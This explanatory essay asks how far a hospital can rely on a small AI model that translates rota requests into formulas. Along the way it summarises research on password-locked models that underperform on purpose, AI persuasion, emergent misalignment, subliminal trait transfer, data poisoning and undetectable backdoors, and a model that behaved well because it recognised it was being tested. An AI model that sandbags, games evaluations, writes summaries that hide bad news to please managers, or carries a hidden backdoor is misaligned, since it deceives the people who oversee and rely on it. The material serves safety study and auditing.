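Some people would argue instead that a translator with 4 billion parameters can't carry out a long plan or talk a manager into anything, so any mistakes it makes will be accidental. If this is true, the hospital can concentrate on counting them.

To find out whether a model lacks an ability, such as planning many steps ahead or changing people's minds, testers give it tasks that require the ability and try hard to get it to succeed. They vary the instructions, allow many attempts, provide tools and train the model further on the task. They have little reason to believe that the ability is missing unless all of this fails. The score on a single try is a poor measure here too, because a model that succeeds once in eight attempts still has the ability.

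Tests can underestimate a model because testers use poor prompts or stop too soon, or because the model performs below its ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied the last case in *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The models looked incapable in ordinary tests without the password. A small amount of further training on good examples often restored their full ability, which is a strong reason to include such training in any test meant to show that a model cannot do something. But further training works less well when testers have no good examples, and Jones and colleagues warn that testers can miss a behaviour by looking for it in the wrong place.

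The evidence on persuasion is less comforting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, and measured how far opinions moved. Larger models were more persuasive on average, which fits the argument from incapacity. But extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. In one version of the training, a second model trained on earlier conversations predicted which of several candidate replies would persuade most, and the system sent that one. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a far more capable model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

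A typical translator has about 8 billion parameters. Nobody would train the ward's translator to win political arguments, and it would have little opportunity to use that skill because it only writes formulas and short summaries. But if the hospital rewards it for summaries that managers approve, the hospital is training it to do something close to persuasion, even if unintentionally. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A test showing that a model can't do something therefore applies only to the weights tested, and each update requires a new test.

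The experiment also shows that a weak model can be part of a persuasive system when something else chooses what it says. In the two-part design, the solver chooses which valid rota the translator describes. If the solver has learned about people from the requests, the translator's weakness offers much less protection. The translator could also leave Ana's extra weekends out of a summary without any plan, just from a habit of omitting what managers tend to dislike.

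## What does knowing the training data reveal about a model?

If a translator tends to leave out what managers dislike, it learned to do so in training. Perhaps its fine-tuning examples included summaries that managers had rated, and the highly rated ones left out bad news. Anyone who could read those examples might spot the problem before the hospital installed the model, without interpreting its weights.

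How much outsiders can find out depends on what the developer releases. At each of the five levels of transparency below, the hospital would learn something different about how training shaped its translator's interpretation of "weekend".

| Level | What outsiders get | What they could learn about "weekend" |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A short description of the kinds and amounts of data | Whether the model learned from English text at all |
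| List of sources | The name and version of every dataset | Whether any dataset contains hospital documents |
| Downloadable corpus | The text itself | How often "weekend" includes Friday night |
| Corpus searchable from outputs | Links from the model's words to matching training text | Which documents contain the phrase the model just wrote |
| Proof of training | Evidence that the released weights came from that text | That no undeclared text taught the model another meaning |

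### What developers disclose

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data before they put a model on the market. Developers use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) to report who provides the model, what kinds of data it was trained on (text, images and so on) and how much. The Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline". California has a similar law. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that such laws won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasoning behind their systems stay hidden.

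Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, some of which cover training data. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about the data behind their models.

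The scores of Alibaba (26) and DeepSeek (32) matter more for a translator because both companies let anyone download their models' weights, and Alibaba's Qwen models are a common starting point for small specialised models. A hospital could inspect every parameter of such a model and still know very little about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable "open" releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

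A few developers publish everything. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, together with the 6 trillion tokens of the main training mix, the data for every later stage, the code, the logs and the intermediate versions. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL follow a similar policy with Apertus. The first version, described in *Apertus* (2025), was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) covers the current models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and lists every training dataset with its version and licence. Anyone can download all of these datasets. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino runs Apertus in-house to translate sensitive government documents, a use similar to the ward's.

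### Searching the corpus from an output

Reading a corpus of 6 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take a person more than 30,000 years. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a tool that finds the longest passages in a model's output that also occur word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. To find a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry, keeps that half of the list, and repeats. With 6 trillion positions, this takes about 43 steps.

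Exact matching is also the tool's weakness. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point scale of how near the top of the list the true source appears. Each changed name had split the passage into short pieces that many documents share. The same thing would happen if the translator learned a mistake from a sentence about doctors and repeated it in one about nurses.

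A match also doesn't show that the matching document had any effect, since the model could have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents. Some developers also train their models not to copy. For example, the Apertus training objective limits how well the model can reproduce its training text, which is good for privacy and copyright but would presumably mean that a tool like OLMoTrace finds fewer matches.

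### Proving which data produced the weights

A developer who publishes a corpus could also have trained on other data. One way to check is to repeat the training, but the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes an alternative that takes less compute. It defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a sceptic which data produced a set of weights. One of the paper's methods relies on the fact that a model briefly fits the text it has just seen better than other text. A sceptic with copies of the model from different points in training can check whether the declared text left this trace at the right time. The method is poor at detecting undeclared text, which may leave the declared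 text's traces intact.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, fill this gap by recording the training itself:

1. At every training step, software on the developer's machines records a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, and another of the data used.
2. Each record incorporates a code computed from the previous one, so nobody can change a record later without breaking the chain.
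3. The software picks about 1% of the steps at random and reruns them, to confirm that the recorded data turn the old weights into the new ones.
4. A sceptic then checks that the chain is intact and ends in the released weights.

Rerunning 1% of the training steps would miss a single false step 99% of the time, but it would probably catch a developer who needs many. The chance of rerunning at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 steps and over 99% for 500. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data for a successful poisoning attack when the changes were spread evenly over the training run. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. An earlier approach based on cryptographic proofs needed up to a second per step for a model with only 10 million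 parameters.

The practical version assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. The sceptic also needs the starting weights. If the hospital's supplier fine-tunes a Qwen model, the record can therefore prove what data the supplier added, but not what data Alibaba used to train the original model.

### Tracing an output to the examples behind it

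Influence functions estimate which training examples were responsible for an output, whether or not the words match. They approximate how the output would have changed if one example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this directly but would take one training run per example. Influence functions estimate it from the finished model:

1. Pick an output and calculate the model's loss on it.
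2. Calculate the gradient of this loss, a list of how much the loss would rise or fall with a small increase in each parameter.
3. Calculate the gradient for a training example in the same way.
4. Combine the two lists into one score, correcting for curvature, which is how sharply the average training loss bends as the parameters change.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other training examples, and sort them by score.

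In symbols, with g for a gradient and H for the table of curvatures:

influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

A high positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the output, so the example helped the model produce it.

This example uses a model whose only parameter is its estimate of how many requests a ward sends each day. It was trained on 100 days with an average of 5 requests, so its estimate is 5. The loss is half the squared error, so each gradient is the estimate minus the true number, and the curvature is 1. One busy training day had 9 requests, so its gradient is 5 − 9 = −4. A new day has 8 requests, so its gradient is 5 − 8 = −3. The score is (−3) × 1 × (−4) = 12, or 0.12 after dividing by the 100 training days. This predicts that the loss on the new day would be 0.12 higher without the busy day in the training data. Retraining without the busy day lowers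 the estimate to 4.96 and raises the loss on the new day from 4.50 to 4.62, which matches the prediction.

A translator with 4 billion parameters would have a curvature table with 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to simplify. GradSim leaves out the correction, while TrackStar and K-FAC approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that for neural networks, the scores approximate a quantity somewhat different from the effect of leaving an example out.

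The method can trace more than a single output, because *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the score for any behaviour that varies smoothly with the parameters. In the ward example, that behaviour could be how much more likely the translator is to produce ∀n ∃w than ∃w ∀n after a certain request.

### How accurate the traces are

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual test of such scores, which is to retrain a model on various subsets of the data and see how well the scores predict the results. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues instead tested whether the highest-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained models of the two smallest GPT-2 designs on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four points of grammar, they trained one model on the full data and another on the same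 data without the sentences that demonstrate it. They then took the test sentences that only the first model got right and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set. They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland.

| What the model had learned | Example | Share of the top ten from the removed set | Keyword search |
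|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
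| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | At most 35% | Worse |

These figures are for the largest models and the best of the three methods. K-FAC did best on grammar, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. The scores compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, so the researchers had to know which was correct. Without this comparison, the method worked much worse for reflexives and words that need a negative.

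Many of the other high-scoring sentences were less directly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, two thirds of the top-ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. The model may really learn from such loosely related sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences from Wikipedia and retrained, accuracy on well-documented facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

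The result for quantifiers is encouraging for a translator, but the test models were at most a tenth the size of a usable one, and putting "few" in the right place is much easier than deciding whether all the nurses share a weekend. If the hospital traced its translator's reading of "weekend" back to the training data, it would probably find some sentences about Friday nights and many that only mention weekends, and someone would have to judge which ones mattered.

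### Narrow training with broad effects

Tracing explains an output after the fact. A hospital would rather know in advance how a set of training data will affect a model, and the effect can be surprising even when the dataset is small and easy to read. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly on subjects that don't appear in those examples.

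*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned versions of a model, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Every version answered each of 168 questions from outside its subject eight times.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to questions on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 of 1,344 (26.8%) |
| Finance | 464 of 1,344 (34.5%) |
| Sports | 367 of 1,344 (27.3%) |

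The three versions also changed in similar ways. The study took 50 misaligned answers from the medical version and measured the probability each version assigned to them, relative to a harmless answer. The finance version gave the misaligned answer a higher relative probability than the original model did in all 50 cases, and the sports version did so in 49. The study selected these cases from the medical version's answers, so the overlap may be smaller in general.

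Someone who read only the medical examples would have predicted bad medical advice but not the misalignment elsewhere. The effect is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The outcome depends on the model as well as the data, so the same examples could be harmless in one translator and damaging in another. The study also tested different learning schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

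A translator's fine-tuning data would consist mostly of formulas, which seem unlikely to have such effects. Summaries written to be slightly misleading in order to please managers are more worrying, because they too are narrow examples of bad behaviour. It is an open question whether training on them would make a model less honest in general.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

With emergent misalignment, an auditor can at least see that something is wrong with the examples. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

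1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews evidence that the trait passes through a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have picked different tokens. Masking these tokens removes most of the effect, but a reader who sees only the numbers cannot tell which tokens they are.

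Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. It appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It was also much stronger when the model had the same standing instructions as in training. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, a Qwen student's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with those instructions ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"), but the figure was 12.9% without them. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

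*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can pass this way too, not just a fondness for animals. In one experiment, the teacher was a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that could count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions became better at counting letters than a control student, which stayed at 26.6%, but was still far less accurate than the teacher.

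A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers a preference for one of 30 colours and found that students' preferences sometimes shifted more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's. A hospital that tested its translator only for the teacher's known faults might therefore miss related faults that the translator had acquired instead.

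The most reassuring finding is that transfer seems to require the teacher and student to have the same base model, meaning the same weights before fine-tuning. *Beyond Owls* repeated the letter-counting experiment with a student from the Nemotron family, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the untouched model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between OLMo and Qwen in either direction and found no transfer. The largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

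A developer with access to the teacher can partly predict the transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied 102 teachers that preferred dogs, all based on Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model. The strength of the teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variation in how the students ranked. For students from other training runs of the same design, it explained between 12% and 44%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the acquired trait from the changes in the student's weights, without using the training data. For traits of this kind, the weights may be more informative than the training data.

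### When the teacher is closed

Subliminal learning matters in practice because developers now commonly train small models on another model's output to make them capable. The models in *Sequent-Prover* also learned to write formulas through this method, called distillation.

Even Olmo 3, one of the most open models, learned partly from text written by less open ones. To teach the 7-billion-parameter version to reason step by step, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.3 million examples. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote the responses for more than three quarters of them, including most of those on mathematics and code. DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses to chat and safety prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test cases for checking the code. In the next stage, the model learned to prefer answers by Qwen 3 32B to answers by the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B. Anyone can download these examples, but nobody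 outside the companies can find out what the models that wrote them were trained on.

Ettinger and colleagues evidently knew that traits can carry over, because they filtered out responses that mentioned other developers, contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Such filters remove only what a reader can recognise, so they would miss a consistent but reasonable-looking choice, for instance if QwQ-32B always took "positive" to exclude zero. Olmo 3 would learn that choice by ordinary imitation, and an auditor who read thousands of examples might never notice that it was a choice.

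Hidden traits passed on subliminally are less of a concern for Olmo 3, because its developers trained the base model from scratch and it shares no weights with Qwen. A supplier who fine-tunes a Qwen model on the output of another version of the same model lacks this protection. The hospital should ask who or what wrote the training examples and, if it was a model, whether it shares a base model with the translator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their output, which gives the hospital a legal reason to ask too.

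A developer can avoid the problem by using an open teacher. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. They trained these students on 1.7 trillion tokens, using the teacher's 256 highest probabilities for each next token as well as the token itself. Training the whole family took less than 12% of the computation used to train the teacher. Outsiders can examine the training data for both the teacher and the students.

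Being this open currently makes a model somewhat less capable. Panferov and colleagues say their models are weak at following instructions and at mathematics, the two skills a translator needs most. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues measured 36.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus and 96.2% for Olmo 3.1 Think, which has less than half as many parameters. The comparison is a little unfair because Apertus did not yet have a mode for step-by-step reasoning. Version 1.5 adds one and raises the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. But much of Olmo's advantage probably comes from what it learned from closed models.

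### Poisoned documents and undetectable backdoors

A data audit would be especially valuable if it could rule out sabotage. Training corpora include a lot of text from the open web, where someone could plant documents to give future models a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant, so the poisoned share could be about 43 times smaller in the largest corpus than in the smallest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

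Spot checks are nearly useless for finding a small number of poisoned documents in a large corpus. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 poisoned ones. An auditor who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one, and might not recognise it. A program can search the whole corpus, but someone has to specify what to search for.

Clean training data don't guarantee a model free of backdoors when the trainer can't be trusted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, for some learning algorithms, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even if the tester has the weights and all the training data. The trainer can do this while using the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers only particular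 kinds of classifier, so it doesn't show that a trainer could do the same to a language model. The proof-of-training methods help because they constrain the trainer as well as the data. Choi and colleagues, for example, have the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that training will use.

### Keeping knowledge out

Developers can also keep a model from learning something by leaving it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The researchers filtered out text on the relevant biology and trained models on the rest. These models knew little about the subject but did as well on general tests as models trained on the unfiltered data. They still knew little about it after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens chosen to teach them the missing material. Methods that try to erase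 knowledge after training are much easier to undo.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge, their test case, out of a model. They filtered the training data and also pushed the model away from that knowledge at intervals during training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

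These results seem to conflict with those of Sindlinger and colleagues, whose models still answered most of the factual questions they had previously got right, even with the supporting sentences removed. The results probably differ because of how much the filters removed. *Deep Ignorance* removed a specialised subject that is rarely mentioned elsewhere in the corpus, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues removed individual facts. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often guess that a city with a Polish-sounding name is in Poland. Filtering is therefore a good way to keep a model ignorant of a subject that the remaining text barely covers.

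Designers of the two-part system would most like to keep manipulation out of the translator, but it is hard to filter out of the training data. A filter could drop sales manuals and guides to persuasion. However, people also flatter, reassure and change the subject in novels, emails and news reports, and the translator has to understand writing like this to tell what a manager wants.

### What an audit of the translator's data could exclude

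A translator needs at least three kinds of data. It needs ordinary English, including the way busy managers write, and this text also contains a great deal about people. It needs formal mathematics in Lean, Z3's language or whatever the solver accepts. To connect the two, it needs requests paired with formulas and solver output paired with summaries.

An audit would do the most good on the paired examples. One expert, spending five minutes on each, could check about 20,000 of them in a working year. A program could narrow the search, for instance by selecting every pair whose formula contains both ∀ and ∃. The audit would probably find mistakes, as experts did when they checked two standard collections for *ReForm*. The English text is far too large to check this way, so an auditor could only search it.

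| Possible fault | What an audit could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped quantifiers | Whether any paired example swaps them | Whether the model slips on wording the examples lack |
| Assuming that weekends start on Saturday | Whether the examples include wards with a Friday night shift | Which meaning the model picks for this ward |
| Summaries that omit bad news | Whether training rewarded summaries for pleasing managers | Whether the model learned the habit from ordinary English |
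| A fault copied from a teacher | Who wrote the examples, and whether the writer shares a base model | Which faults a closed teacher has |
| A backdoor | Whether the data contain any known trigger | Whether there is one that nobody knows to look for |

Even a perfect set of training pairs would not prevent random slips or all systematic misreadings, because a model has to generalise to requests it has never seen. For these faults, the data are most useful in deciding what to test. If none of the pairs mentions a Friday night shift, the hospital can start by testing requests that do.

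An audit can rule out some knowledge with confidence. If no training document contains Ana's phone number, and a record of the training proves that there was no undeclared text, then the translator does not know the number, because it could not have worked it out from anything else. The same is true of the ward's private records and of anything written after the corpus was collected. An audit cannot rule out general knowledge about people in this way, because almost every document in the corpus contributes a little to it.

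## How much understanding is enough to rely on a translator?

No hospital today can get a full explanation of its translator, a proof of how it will handle every request, or a complete account of what it learned in training. But people already rely on translating tools they only partly understand. The most familiar is the compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. Almost every program on the hospital's computers has passed through one. Software engineers have two good ways to justify relying on a compiler, and only one requires anyone to understand how it works.

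### A proof about the compiler or a check on its output

Compilers make mistakes that often go unnoticed. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random test programs in the C programming language, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the results. If two compiled versions agreed and a third differed, the third compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested turned some valid programs into wrong code without warning, including several that companies use for safety-critical equipment. When compiled with one version of the popular compiler GCC, for example, a test program treated 1 as greater than 255.

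One remedy is to prove that the compiler is correct. CompCert, which Leroy describes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), comes with a machine-checked proof about the observable behaviour of programs, meaning whether they finish, whether they crash, and what they take in and put out. If S is the original program and C is the compiled one, the proof guarantees that, as long as S cannot crash:

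every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S

This guarantee holds for every program that CompCert compiles without reporting an error. It rules out only silent mistakes, so a compiler that reported an error every time would also meet it, though it would be useless.

The other remedy, translation validation, leaves the compiler unexplained. After each run, a separate program called a validator compares C with S and approves C only if it can establish the property above. If someone proves that the validator never approves a wrong translation, the unexplained compiler and the validator together are as trustworthy as a verified compiler. But no program can settle every such comparison, so the validator will reject some correct translations. According to the CompCert project's news page, CompCert itself has used this approach since 2013 for one step, which decides where the processor keeps each value.

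In the two-part design, the solver is like the unexplained compiler and the proof checker is its validator, but the translator has no validator.

Yang and colleagues also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover. Two more came from an error in the specification, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one processor instruction, so the proof was valid for a slightly different processor. Another program caught the oversized numbers before the code could run. The proof did cover CompCert's optimising stages, and there they found none of the bugs they had found in those stages of every other compiler. A mistranslated request is an error in the specification, like the missing limit.

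### How aviation decides which tools to examine

Aircraft software has to meet strict standards, and its developers use many tools to write and check it. In FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the American regulator accepts a set of rules for deciding how much evidence each tool needs. Developers who want to rely on a tool's output without checking it must first "qualify" the tool. The amount of evidence depends on what an error in the tool could do and on how much harm a failure of the aircraft software could cause. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains the five resulting levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

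| What the tool does | Software level A (worst failures) | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Performs a check and justifies skipping others | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Performs a check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool at qualification level TQL-1 has to meet 76 objectives, while a tool at TQL-5 has to meet only 14. At TQL-5, developers need no evidence about how the tool was built, which the forum calls a "full black box approach". But this level is open only to tools that cannot themselves introduce an error into the aircraft software.

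A tool needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output. Most aircraft projects use an ordinary compiler without qualifying it, because they test the compiled software anyway. But a program that writes level A code from diagrams needs TQL-1 if nobody compares the code with the diagrams.

Understanding a translator can reduce the testing its output needs. Aircraft makers long used compilers that nobody had proved correct and tested the compiled code instead. CompCert has been proved correct, and at the beginning of 2026 it was the first compiler to earn credit towards the certification of critical avionics software, in a computer for the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests on the compiled code.

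Under these rules, the ward's translator would resemble the program that writes code from diagrams, because its formula determines the rota. The translator would need no qualification if a colleague who knows the notation checked every formula against the manager's request. Otherwise it would need a good deal, although a bad rota is less serious than most failures of aircraft software. Qualification applies only to a particular version of a tool in a particular setting. If either changes, the FAA expects developers to analyse the effects and, where necessary, verify the tool again. This is manageable when a few lines of a compiler change, but an update to a translator can change billions of parameters at once.

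### Why nobody can prove a translation from English correct

CompCert's guarantee compares the behaviours of two programs, which is possible only because both languages have exact definitions. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and 52 unspecified, so Leroy had to settle a number of these points before proving anything. Because English has no exact definition, a validator for the ward could not compare a formula with what the manager meant, though it could compare one formula with another, as several of the outside checks do.

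Listing the permitted readings of every sentence would not solve the problem. When C allows a program's steps to run in several orders, a compiler may choose any of them, and programmers must write code that works with all of them. A translator following the same rule could choose either reading of "every nurse gets a weekend off", since English allows both. A formula requiring all the nurses to share one weekend would count as a correct translation, and the manager would still hear that no rota exists.

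The hospital therefore has to combine imperfect checks with evidence about the model itself. People disagree about how much evidence the hospital needs. Some want a full explanation of the model, others would settle for ruling out particular hazards, and others think a good track record is enough without any explanation.

### Does anyone have to understand the whole model?

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the sparse models, argues for pursuing full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares this to debugging a program. Programmers can print individual values as the program runs, but each one reveals little, and the overall picture may be misleading. With a debugger, they can stop the program and inspect everything, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works have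 a better idea of when it will stop working.

On the ward, this argument is strongest when every test has passed. If every weekend in the tests was Saturday and Sunday, we cannot tell from the results whether the translator uses the ward's own definition of a weekend. Someone who understood the model could tell the manager in advance whether adding a Friday night shift would cause trouble.

Requiring full understanding of a model before using it as a translator would exclude every model available. Gao does not say that people should wait for full understanding before using a model. Gao reports that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations that researchers can devise, so the field measures its progress with weaker tests.

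A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal of full understanding makes sense. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, the commenter argued, nobody could achieve it, because the model contains too much detail about the world for one person to hold in mind. Having plenty of time to look up each answer would not help enough, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. People could aim instead for answers that are fairly reliable but unproven. Even that is hard, because when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often take over some of its work, which makes the first part look less important than it was. The commenter supported most of the research and objected mainly to presenting something probably impossible as the goal.

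A more modest version of the ambitious programme would prove claims that hold for every input in a limited set. Researchers would locate the mechanism behind an unwanted behaviour, change it in a predictable way, and certify that the behaviour never occurs within the set, without claiming anything about other inputs. Software engineers do something similar when they prove that one routine never misuses memory without proving that the whole program never crashes.

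For the ward, the set could be every sentence of the form "every [job] on [ward] gets a [day] off". With 200 jobs, 40 wards and 50 ways to name a day, that makes 400,000 sentences. A computer that translates ten a second could test them all in about 11 hours, without anyone understanding the model. Understanding becomes valuable when the set is too large to test in full but can still be defined exactly. For example, if managers could add a note of up to 20 tokens, there would be too many sentences to test, but we could try to prove that no note makes the translator swap the quantifiers.

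But some notes should have that effect. If the manager adds "Dev is getting married and everyone is invited", she may want the formula with one shared weekend. The claim would have to specify which notes justify the second reading, and nobody can do that without the exact definition that English lacks. Universal claims suit behavior that is wrong in every context, such as changing the formula because of a nurse's surname.

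Another commenter, a mathematician, wondered whether researchers might find a good explanation for each of many small regions of the data without finding one that covers them all. The hospital could then have one explanation for requests about weekends and another for requests about night shifts, but none for requests that mention both.

### Is it enough to rule out particular hazards?

Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition on a 113-hour clock, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that no longer aims for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team was disappointed by progress towards them. It now picks specific safety problems and judges each method by how much it helps to solve them.

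The main example comes from Anthropic's existing tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Researchers compared its activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction from the activations while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the tests had given a false result.

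In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to deceive. In one of Anthropic's exercises, a team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Investigators can therefore find some faults that nobody has described to them.

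Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways bring this kind of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They state a claim, list what could make it false, and explain why each of these hazards is under control. For the ward, the claim might be that a translation error will not leave patients without enough nurses or mislead the manager about the rota.

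| Hazard | Why it might be under control | What would undermine the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped quantifiers | A second translator would write a different formula | Both translators misread the same wording |
| Wrong meaning of "weekend" | Tests include wards with a Friday night shift | The ward changes its shifts |
| A summary that omits bad news | The manager also sees the grid | The answer is too long for her to read |
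| A backdoor | A record of the training shows where every example came from | The supplier started from a model with no such record |

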